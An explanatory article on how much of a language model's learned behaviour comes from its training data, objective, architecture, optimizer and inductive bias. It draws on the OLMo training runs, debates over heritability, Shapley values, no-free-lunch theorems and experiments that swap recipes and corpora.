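# How much of a model's learned behavior comes from its data, its objective, its architecture and its inductive bias

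## What shapes a model's behavior during training?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them automatically. A developer chooses the text to train on, a score to improve, the structure of the network and a rule for adjusting the weights. If the finished model flatters its users or is good at algebra, any of those choices might be responsible, and so might the random starting numbers.

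The *architecture* is the fixed structure of the network. Most language models are transformers, in which the representation of each token draws directly on earlier tokens, while a state-space model carries forward a running summary of the text. The *objective* is the loss that training lowers or the reward that it raises. The *optimizer* is the rule that uses gradients to update the weights. For each weight, the gradient gives how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) computes the gradient on a small batch of data and moves the weights in the opposite direction. Adam and its variant AdamW also rescale each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. The *seed* is the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

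### Dispositions, capabilities and single outputs

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model replies that this is right. That reply is a single output, and a second try might produce a correction, because models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution. If the model agrees with users' mistakes across hundreds of topics and phrasings, it has a *disposition*, a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many prompts. The ability to answer a neutral question about the wall correctly is a *capability*. A model may well have this capability and still be disposed to agree with users who are wrong.

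*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "propensity" for much the same thing. A propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to a capability, which is what it can do. The paper lists 28 propensities, from risk aversion to ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering like an expert without the knowledge. Propensities and capabilities have to be measured differently, because more capability generally means more success, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. Each test item in the battery therefore has an interval on a scale from −3 to +3, and a system should succeed on the item if its own level of the propensity falls within that interval. The method is new. A language model that rated 8,374 items without seeing the intended intervals recovered both endpoints exactly for 30.5% of them and came within one level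 on both for 83.2%.

Test scores can mix up a system's skill with its tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skill and little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Its low score would be a poor measure of its skill.

### One training run, stage by stage

OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), is convenient to study because AI2 released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran every stage after pretraining with a tiny part of the text replaced, and listed the settings. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger successor and describes its data sources in more detail.

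Training begins with random weights. Before the first update, neither the data nor the objective has affected the model, so its behavior depends only on its architecture, the range its initial weights are drawn from, and the random seed. At this point it assigns roughly equal probability to each token in a vocabulary of about 100,000.

Pretraining comes next and takes up most of the computation. OLMo 2 1B went through 4 trillion tokens of general text in some 1.9 million updates, with AdamW as the optimizer. The objective is the cross-entropy loss, the average surprise at each next token:

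$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A token adds 0.69 to the summed loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. Chance affects training through the order of the text. Developers select the text rather than sampling the internet at random. To find good proportions for Olmo 3's mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, the team trained many very small models on different mixtures. The resulting mix had a larger share of science and software than the web does. The team also repeated some web pages up to seven times, choosing those that a quality classifier ranked highest. This stage produces a *base model*, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant.

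*Midtraining* is a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected mix of data, often including mathematics, code and instructions. OLMo 2 1B was trained on 50 billion tokens in this phase, with the same loss and optimizer as before, while the learning rate (the step size) fell to zero. AI2 ran the phase with three seeds. Midtraining starts from already trained weights, so the seed mainly determines the order of the data, but it still affects the results. Two midtraining runs of Olmo 3 32B with different seeds scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a suite of mathematics tests, and the team averaged their weights into a model that scored 69.7. Fixing the seed doesn't remove every source of accidental variation. Banaei and colleagues kept AI2's seed and data order but used 16 graphics processors where AI2 had used 256, and different code for part of the arithmetic. They could not rule out that these changes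 explained some of the differences they found between the runs on documents that neither had trained on.

An experiment at this stage also shows how a disposition can hide a capability. Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on instruction data that contained the special markers a chat program puts around each turn. The model then produced the markers in its own answers. Its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, dropped from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02.

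A base model is as likely to continue a question with more questions as to answer it. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains it to reproduce chosen responses to prompts. For OLMo 2 1B, SFT made two passes over 861,812 examples. It kept pretraining's cross-entropy objective and AdamW optimizer, but computed the loss only over the assistant's words. A random seed set the order of the examples.

*Preference training* pushes the model toward responses that people or a reward model prefer. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on people's choices and then train the language model to score well with it. OLMo 2 1B used direct preference optimization (DPO), which works from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The data were 371,767 pairs, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ to a prompt $x$. The loss for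 one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{1}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the end of SFT, $|y|$ is the length of a response, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 5 in this run. The loss falls when the chosen response's probability, relative to the frozen copy, grows faster than the rejected response's. The optimizer is AdamW, and the pairs are again in random order.

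The last stage is reinforcement learning, which uses a dataset of prompts with no responses to imitate. OLMo 2 1B trained on 29,689 prompts in mathematics and instruction following, then on 7,499 in mathematics alone. At each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 48 prompts, and a program checked them. The update, again by AdamW, makes responses that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely, with a small penalty for drifting away from the model as it was at the start of the stage. Chance affects this stage more than any since the starting weights were set, because it determines every token of every response as well as the order of the prompts. The update can't reinforce a good solution that the model never happens to write. However, the steps are tiny, with a learning rate about 150 times smaller than at the start of midtraining.

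### Inductive bias

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so something besides the data must lead a learner to pick the straight line. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the factors other than the data that influence which solutions a network finds. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) likewise defines the preference as independent of the observed data.

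Architecture is the familiar source of inductive bias. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner, and it can learn to classify images from less data than a network without that structure. Starting weights matter too. Bencomo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples after researchers had tuned its starting weights on related tasks; the same architecture needed roughly 20,000 examples when its starting weights were random. There is also evidence that changing only the optimizer can change the solution a network learns.

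Inductive bias is the preference for some solutions over others that the architecture, optimizer and starting weights produce together. Asking how much of a behavior came from the architecture and how much from inductive bias therefore counts the architecture twice.

### Where the categories blur

Data and objective are the hardest of these factors to separate. A label such as "chosen" or "rejected" is part of the dataset, but it also determines which way the loss pushes the model. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on responses from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made Olmo 3 Think worse. When they instead paired responses from Qwen3 32B with poorer ones from a much smaller Qwen model and trained with DPO, Olmo 3 Think improved. This changed both the text and the objective. A dataset can also contain text that the objective does not score. SFT on OLMo 2 computes no loss on the user's messages.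 In the midtraining run of Banaei and colleagues, a filter against repetitive text switched off the loss for two of the documents they had inserted, so those documents stayed in the training stream but contributed no gradient.

In reinforcement learning, the reward affects what data the model trains on. It changes the model, and the changed model writes different responses, which become the next training data. In Olmo 3, the reward also helps select the prompts, because the training code discards any group of responses that all earned the same reward and so give no gradient. For open-ended chat, the reward comes from another language model acting as a judge.

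SFT responses are usually written by another model, called a *teacher model*. Olmo 3 Think learned mathematics, code and precise instruction following largely from QwQ-32B's responses, and general chat from DeepSeek R1's. Whatever shaped the teacher, including its architecture and objectives, also affects the student through these responses. Developers filter out some of this influence. Ettinger and colleagues removed responses that named other developers, gave date cutoffs or reflected Chinese political values. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that AI2's staff had already found that synthetic examples with date cutoffs correlated with a habit of opening replies with "As an AI language model...". They filtered those examples out of the SFT mix for the 1B model, but reported no controlled test of whether the examples caused the habit.

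Pretraining starts from random weights, but SFT starts from weights already trained on four trillion tokens, so much of the inductive bias of fine-tuning comes from earlier data. AdamW also carries its running averages of past gradients from pretraining into midtraining.

Data can also hold assumptions that people usually build into the network. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts data augmentation as a sort of inductive bias, because adding rotated copies of an image assumes that rotation leaves the answer unchanged. A bias can also move between architecture and optimizer. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) discuss a method that replaces each weight with a power of another number. If that power is the square with the sign kept, $\theta = \phi|\phi|$, then a small gradient step on $\phi$ moves $\theta$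 by an amount proportional to $|\theta|$ times the ordinary gradient. Weights near zero hardly move, so training favors solutions in which most weights stay near zero. A developer can get the same effect without changing the network by having the optimizer scale each step by $|\theta|$.

### Is the model its dataset?

James Betker (2023) made the boldest claim for data in a short blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, arguing that nearly every model with enough weights and training time converges to the same point when trained on the same dataset. Betker's examples are image generators. Betker reported that large convolutional networks produce the same images as vision transformers, and that models that build an image piece by piece produce the same images as diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it. Betker argued that architecture, optimizer and other settings affect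 only how efficiently a model uses computation to approximate the dataset. Betker concluded that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else," and that the names ChatGPT and Claude therefore refer to datasets.

Betker based the post on almost a year of training a large number of generative models at OpenAI, and it contains no measurements or controlled comparisons. The strength of its claim about chatbots also depends on what "dataset" covers. If the word includes preference labels and the responses a model generates during reinforcement learning, it also includes a good part of the objective.

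The rival claim is that the training procedure determines which solution a network learns when the data allow several. Pascanu and colleagues point out that a neural network's loss has many low points, so two optimizers that start from the same weights can reach different ones and produce networks that behave differently on new inputs. If there were only one low point, working optimizers would differ only in speed. A network that learns to add, for instance, may find the general procedure or a set of shortcuts that works only for numbers in a limited range. In their account, the architecture and size of a network limit which functions it could compute, while the optimizer, the data and the rest of the training procedure limit which of those it actually reaches. They consider it unrealistic to expect a system to learn everything from data, since every training setup contains biases that somebody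 chose, knowingly or not. Their position paper includes experiments on small networks trained on handwritten digits, and they describe its examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method.

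## Can behavior be divided into shares at all?

The question "How much of this chatbot's flattery comes from its data?" could refer to any of three numbers. The first is how much less the chatbot would flatter people if its developer had used other training text. The second is how much of the variation in flattery among a group of, say, fifty chatbots goes along with variation in their data. The third is the share of one model's behavior that comes from data, as in "70% data, 30% objective". These numbers are easy to confuse. Betker's claim that the dataset determines a model's behavior reads like a share of 100%, but the evidence for it is about variation among models, since it consists of different networks producing the same images after training on the same data.

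Geneticists and philosophers of biology have argued for decades over the same problem, with genes and environment in place of architecture and data.

### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the population geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the idea that a trait's heritability shows how much a change of environment could alter it. If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of what he contributed. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks. When causes interact like this, an individual result can't be divided into shares, so it would be just as absurd to split a man's height into inches that came from his genes and inches that came from his environment.

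The causes of a single event can sometimes be divided into shares. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add. A physicist can therefore work out which force is larger by examining that particle alone. Sober contrasts this with the effects of genes and environment on a person's height, because no law gives the height that genes would produce on their own. Comparing those effects requires facts about other people, not just about how that person grew.

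A neural network's final weights are its starting weights plus the sum of all the training updates, but this sum can't be split into separate shares for the data, objective, architecture and inductive bias. Each update depends on the text in the batch, the loss, the network that the gradient passes through, the optimizer's rule and the weights left by all the earlier updates, so no part of it comes from the data alone.

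### Four models, several answers

Suppose a team trains four models, which differ only in whether the architecture and the data are old or new. The scores are invented:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| **Old architecture** | 10 | 20 |
| **New architecture** | 12 | 40 |

The whole upgrade gains 30 points. If the team keeps the new architecture but goes back to the old data, the score falls by 28. If it keeps the new data but goes back to the old architecture, the score falls by 20. Both figures correctly measure the effect of undoing one change, but they add up to 48, 18 more than the total gain. Those 18 points are the *interaction* between the two changes. The new data gains 10 points with the old architecture and 28 with the new one.

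Making one change at a time produces figures that add up to 30, but the split depends on the order of the changes, even though the finished model is the same. If the team changes the data first, the score goes from 10 to 20 to 40, so data gets 10 points and architecture gets 20. If it changes the architecture first, the score goes from 10 to 12 to 40, so architecture gets 2 points and data gets 28.

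The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members, averages each factor's gain over every possible order. Here data gets (10 + 28)/2 = 19 points and architecture gets (20 + 2)/2 = 11. These are the expected gains if a coin toss decides which change comes first. They add up to the total gain of 30, and a factor that never affected any score would get zero. This would be a reasonable way for a company to split a bonus between its data team and its architecture team.

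However, the 19 points do not match the effect of any change the team could make, since switching the data gains either 10 points or 28. With two factors, the Shapley value splits the 18-point interaction equally, so data gets its own 10 points plus 9, and architecture gets its own 2 plus 9. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and the four scores are equally consistent with any other split. The calculation also leaves out the 10 points that the old model already had. Adding factors requires many more trained models. With two versions each of the data, objective, architecture, optimizer and seed, covering all 120 orders would take 32.

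Even the size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the model with both changes had scored 24 instead of 40. The interaction would be 2 points. But the new architecture multiplies the old score by 1.2 and the new data multiplies it by 2, and 10 × 1.2 × 2 is 24, so on a logarithmic scale the two effects would add and the interaction would be zero.

### Shares of the variation

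Scientists who can't divide up an individual often turn to a population. The *analysis of variance* splits the variation in a trait (the average squared distance from the mean) into parts that go with different factors. Heritability is one such share. In its broad sense it is

$$h_b^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_P}$$

where $V_P$ is the total variance of the trait and $V_G$ is the part due to genetic differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* explains that the rest includes the variance due to environment, a term for interaction, and a term for covariance, which arises when certain genotypes tend to occur in certain environments.

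The same analysis applies to the four models. If all four are equally common, their mean score is 20.5 and their variance is 140.75. Models with old data average 11 and models with new data average 30, so each group's average is 9.5 points from the overall mean. Data therefore contributes 9.5² = 90.25, or 64% of the variance. By the same method, architecture contributes 21% and the interaction the remaining 14% or so.

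Now suppose the new data becomes popular and nine models in ten use it, while the two architectures remain equally common. The four scores don't change, but architecture now explains 68% of the variance and data only 27%, because most models use the same data. Lewontin called the analysis of variance "local" because its result depends on which combinations are common in the population.

Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. Suppose nine models in ten use the old data, which makes the variance about 43. If every developer switches to the new data, the variance rises to 100 even though the data no longer varies, because the gap between the architectures grows from 2 points to 20.

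A factor's share of the variance depends on how widely it varies, even when factors don't interact. Take a score that is the sum of two independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each factor explains half the variance. If one of them ranges from 0 to 10 instead, its variance is a hundred times larger, so it explains 100/101 of the total, or about 99%, even though one unit of either factor still adds one point. A factor that doesn't vary explains none of the variance. *Commonly used estimates of the genetic contribution to disease* gives the example of a population in which everyone smokes equally. Smoking would explain none of the variance in lung cancer risk there, but it would still be the main cause of lung cancer. Similarly, being a transformer explains none of the variance among a hundred transformers.

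A variance share therefore needs a stated set of models. *Diversity and its causes* raises this problem for genetics, with the question of whether an analysis should weight all genotypes and environments equally, follow the researcher's interests, or use the mix that history produced. For language models, the set could be every combination that someone could train, or the models now on sale, perhaps weighted by their number of users. Each would give a different percentage. Among the models now on sale, the factors may also be correlated, since a developer with a new architecture has often collected new data too. Lewontin described how badly such correlations can mislead. If genes affect skin color, and employers discriminate by skin color, economic success counts as heritable under the standard model.

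Variance shares do have defenders. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* points out that knowing how cholesterol blocks an artery does not show how large a risk it poses or how much exercise reduces that risk. Researchers have to study variation to find out. Lewontin accepted two uses in human genetics: predicting how fast selection could change a population and, in some cases, reconstructing how selection acted on it in the past. The formula for the prediction is $R = h^2 S$, where $h^2$ is heritability in a narrower sense that counts only the additive effects of genes. If a breeder picks parents that are 10 cm taller than average ($S$) and the heritability is 0.4, the offspring should be about 4 cm taller than average ($R$).

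Lewontin also agreed that when effects add, the analysis of variance can reveal how the causes work. The dispute is partly about how often effects add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many evolutionary biologists assume that interactions and covariance are generally small. Lewontin called the belief that interactions matter less than separate effects a prejudice, and warned that a study covering a narrow range of environments will usually underestimate them. Data on the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures showed strong interaction, with some genotypes surviving better than others at one temperature and worse at another. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, compared Lewontin's view with philosopher Neven Sesardic's criticism of the case against heritability, and concluded that the two had different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes.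 The purpose matters for AI as well. A variance share is a fair answer to someone who wants to know why fifty existing chatbots differ, but a developer who wants to know what a new dataset would do needs an estimate of that dataset's effect.

### Why data alone can't settle a generalization

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that data can never account for all of any learner's behavior. A learner that treats every logically possible rule as equally good can't classify anything it has not already seen.

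*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the problem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tasted six of the eight kinds and disliked them all. Of the 256 ways to label the eight kinds as tasty or not, four fit what the person has tasted. For each of the two untasted kinds, two of those four labelings call it tasty and two do not. Anyone who expects the seventh kind to be bad as well is therefore relying on something besides the data, namely an inductive bias.

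*The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves a general version, now known as a *no-free-lunch theorem*. For any two learning algorithms, there are loosely "as many" possible truths for which the first has the lower expected error on unseen examples as there are for which the second does. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's smallest case, the task is to predict on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, so there are eight possible histories. Any fixed rule for predicting from past breakfasts makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last, so every rule is wrong half the time on average. The theorem also covers cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on held-out data. Over all possible truths, choosing the method that does worst on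 that data works equally well.

Wolpert's theorem gives every possible truth equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since even after a thousand tasty breakfasts, the next is as likely to be bad as good. They reject Wolpert's conclusion that all algorithms are equivalent, but keep a weaker result that doesn't need the equal weights. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. This is enough to show that a dataset alone can't determine a model's behavior on new inputs.

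Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data do not resemble a random draw from all possible datasets. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. At most one in 512 bit strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets compress far better than that, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have a matching bias toward simple patterns.

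In one experiment, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. The networks generalized well, although their architecture was designed for photographs and the tables had no spatial structure. In another experiment, GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. GPT-3 might have learned that tendency from its training text, so the researchers also tested GPT-2 networks with random weights. These untrained networks were already far more likely to produce simple repeating patterns of two tokens than complicated ones. The bias was stronger in pretrained GPT-2.

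Wolpert had already answered earlier arguments of this type, which used ideas about program length to try to refute the theorems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert argues that they simply assumed a distribution that favored simplicity. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is applied to, and showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't establish which algorithm will do well on them. Goldblum and colleagues improve on the earlier arguments by measuring simplicity in both real datasets and real networks. But their reply still depends on the networks having a bias. It shows that many networks share a useful one, which is compatible with Mitchell's argument.

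A shared bias could also explain what Betker saw. If all large networks favor much the same simple solutions, swapping one for another will change little, and data will explain nearly all the variation among them, even though the bias is essential to the result. How far networks share this bias is a separate question. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers do a limited amount of computation per input, which rules out many simple algorithms that would generalize well. Networks can also fit the same training data and behave differently on new inputs, a condition called *underspecification*. And a preference for repeating patterns in ten-token strings is very weak evidence of whether a chatbot will flatter its users.

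### Contrasts between named alternatives

A question about causes has a definite answer once it names what the cause is being compared with. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as

$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W)$$

where $E$ is the effect, $C_1$ is the actual level of the cause, $C_0$ is a named alternative and $W$ is everything else, held fixed. In Northcott's invented example, a genetically modified plant with expensive fertilizer grows to 85 units. With average fertilizer it would have reached 55, so the expensive fertilizer made a difference of 30. With a normal breed it would have reached 80, so the breed made a difference of 5.

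Northcott thinks that such figures do assign responsibility within a single case, even when causes interact, which Lewontin thought impossible. But the assignment depends on which alternatives are chosen for comparison. If the alternatives are "no genes" and "no environment", there is no plant in either case, so each factor is responsible for the full 85 units. Similarly, if the alternatives for a language model are "no data" and "no network", each factor is responsible for all of the learned behavior.

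The choice of alternatives can also change which factor matters more. In an analysis of variance across Northcott's whole field, fertilizer scores 5,400 and breed only 150. But suppose the farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilizers, which adds 3 units to the average height, or the modified breed for the whole field, which adds 5. The breed is then the better purchase. If the options are instead a much better mix of fertilizers, which adds 7.5 units, and a partial change of breed, which adds 2.5, the farmer should buy the fertilizer.

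A developer can ask a question of the same form about training. For example, how much more often does a model agree with mistaken users after preference training on dataset A than on dataset B, if the base model and the rest of the training are the same? The developer should repeat each run with several seeds, because the seed alone can change the results, as it did in Olmo 3's midtraining.

If the answer might depend on the architecture, the developer can train both architectures on both datasets and report all four results. Lewontin wanted geneticists to do the equivalent by studying the *norm of reaction*, the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. This is impossible for people because nobody can raise the same person twice, but a developer can train the same network again on different data, and the main obstacle is cost.

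## What happens when data, architecture and optimizer are swapped one at a time?

In September 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment on language models by Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text corpus, then trained every recipe on every corpus, for 49 combinations. This design resembles what Lewontin wanted geneticists to do. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer, the range of the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and similar settings. The recipes run from GPT-2's, the oldest, to OLMo 2's, the newest. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and much more carefully filtered.

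The experiment covers pretraining only. A model's loss depends on the text it trained on, so Patel and Han instead compared the models' capability, measured by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

### Compute multipliers

Patel and Han expressed the gains as *compute multipliers*. Researchers count training compute in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications) and often estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If an old recipe needs $10^{19}$ FLOPs to reach a certain score and a new recipe needs $2.5\times10^{18}$ to reach the same score, the new recipe has a compute multiplier of 4.

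Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual interpretation, which is that the new recipe in effect makes the developer's budget four times larger. On a graph of score against log compute, the new recipe's curve lies to the left of the old one. If the curves are parallel, the multiplier is the same for every budget. If the new curve is steeper, the multiplier grows with the budget, so a single number is correct at only one budget.

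Developers use the same measure to decide what goes into a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested each change to the model or the data on a series of increasingly large models, and accepted it if it reliably raised compute efficiency without harming stability or scores on other tests.

At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, Patel and Han found a multiplier of 12.0 for the change from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus, and 3.7 for the change from GPT-2's recipe to OLMo 2's. They ran at least three seeds for these estimates. This is a small budget, enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. By the same estimate, OLMo 2 1B's pretraining took over 2,000 times as much compute.

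The two figures are specific to these corpora, these recipes and this test. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus that includes research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and expect that a coding test would have produced very different numbers. Most of the corpora were also selected from the same web crawl, so the 12.0 mainly reflects better filtering and is weak evidence about the effect of new sources of text.

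All seven architectures are transformers, and every run used the same tokenizer and context length. Many recipe changes since GPT-2 were meant to stop large training runs from breaking down, which is rarely a problem at 290 million parameters. Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. They also suspect that small models benefit especially from clean text because they have little capacity to waste. Both points suggest that the advantage of data over recipes could be smaller in large models, but the experiment can't show whether it is.

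### Do the gains combine?

Patel and Han also tested whether good data helps some recipes more than others. At $3.16\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, they fitted the scores of all 49 combinations with a formula that has no interaction in it:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} + \text{recipe effect} + \text{corpus effect}$$

This formula explained 88% of the variance. They concluded that the gains from recipes and data are mostly independent.

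The other 12% is a mixture of interaction and noise. Each combination was run with only one seed, so nobody can tell whether a surprisingly high score came from a good match between recipe and corpus or from a lucky run. A second run of each combination would separate the two, because any difference between matching runs must be noise. The formula also has so many adjustable numbers that it would explain about a quarter of the variance even if all 49 scores were random.

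A fit of 88% is also compatible with a large interaction. For the four invented models in the previous section, a formula of this kind explains about 86% of the variance, even though the new data adds 10 points with one architecture and 28 with the other.

The gains seem to combine differently when measured as compute multipliers. If they were independent on this scale, switching both corpus and recipe should give a multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over the six years. The new corpus alone gives 12.0, so the new recipe seems to add very little.

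These results are compatible because the formula adds up test points at a fixed compute budget, while the multipliers compare budgets at a fixed score. A model trained on the new corpus reaches the old score with less than a tenth of the compute, and the new recipe may help less at such a small budget. Patel and Han think many recipe improvements depend on scale. Better data and better recipes may also partly fix the same problems.

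### Interaction inside a recipe

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers of 3.6 million parameters that differed in one component and compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer activation function, the formula a network applies to its intermediate values, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving the normalization step, which rescales the intermediate values, from after each block to before it reduced compute by a factor of 1.87. Using AdamW instead of SGD reduced it by a factor of 1.67, while the choice among three common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

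They then built a "Retro" transformer with four older components at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and updates a memory after each. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was 7.9 times as efficient.

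Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Testing one old part at a time would therefore overestimate how much each modern part had contributed. Optimizers are a likely example, since Adam makes transformers more efficient but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

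The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes, but when Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead, they got 2.7 and 5.9. The Retro transformer's 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

This can be reconciled with the additive scores in the grid of 49. Patel and Han always swapped whole recipes, whose parts researchers had already adjusted to work together, so their experiment could not pair a 2025 normalization step with a mismatched 2019 position encoding. Gundlach and colleagues did create such mismatches, but they trained every model on the same corpus, so they could not test whether data and architecture interact. The two studies also use different scales of measurement. When both groups multiply compute gains, their predictions are too high by a factor of almost three (21.7 instead of 7.9, and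 44 instead of 15).

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target to 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The gaps between the modern and Retro transformers and between AdamW and SGD hardly changed with scale. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the curves imply that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

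That number is uncertain. Epoch AI pointed out that in an earlier version of the work, the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOPs while the estimates went up to $10^{23}$. In the later version, Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. Even in the more stable of their two calculations, this changed their estimate of the total efficiency gain since the LSTM from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Still, the measured part of the curves shows that a grid made only of transformers leaves out a large architectural effect. The 3.7 for recipes would probably have been higher if the oldest recipe had been an LSTM.

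### Comparing models at equal loss

Some experiments remove efficiency from the comparison by testing whether two models that are equally good at one thing are also equally good at another. The method comes from research on image classifiers, where a similar puzzle arose over CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the same test, while CLIP models lost only 6.

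CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption. A model that does better on the original test usually does better on the new one too, so they subtracted this effect:

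$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on ImageNet, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new test, and $\beta$ is the accuracy that ordinary ImageNet models with the same $\text{acc}_1$ would have on the new test. The difference $\rho$ is the model's *effective robustness*.

To isolate the role of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs and this text with the contrastive loss, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The model trained with text was no more robust. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images as an explanation, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was robust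 mainly because its images were more diverse. Captions helped indirectly, by allowing developers to use varied images that nobody had labeled.

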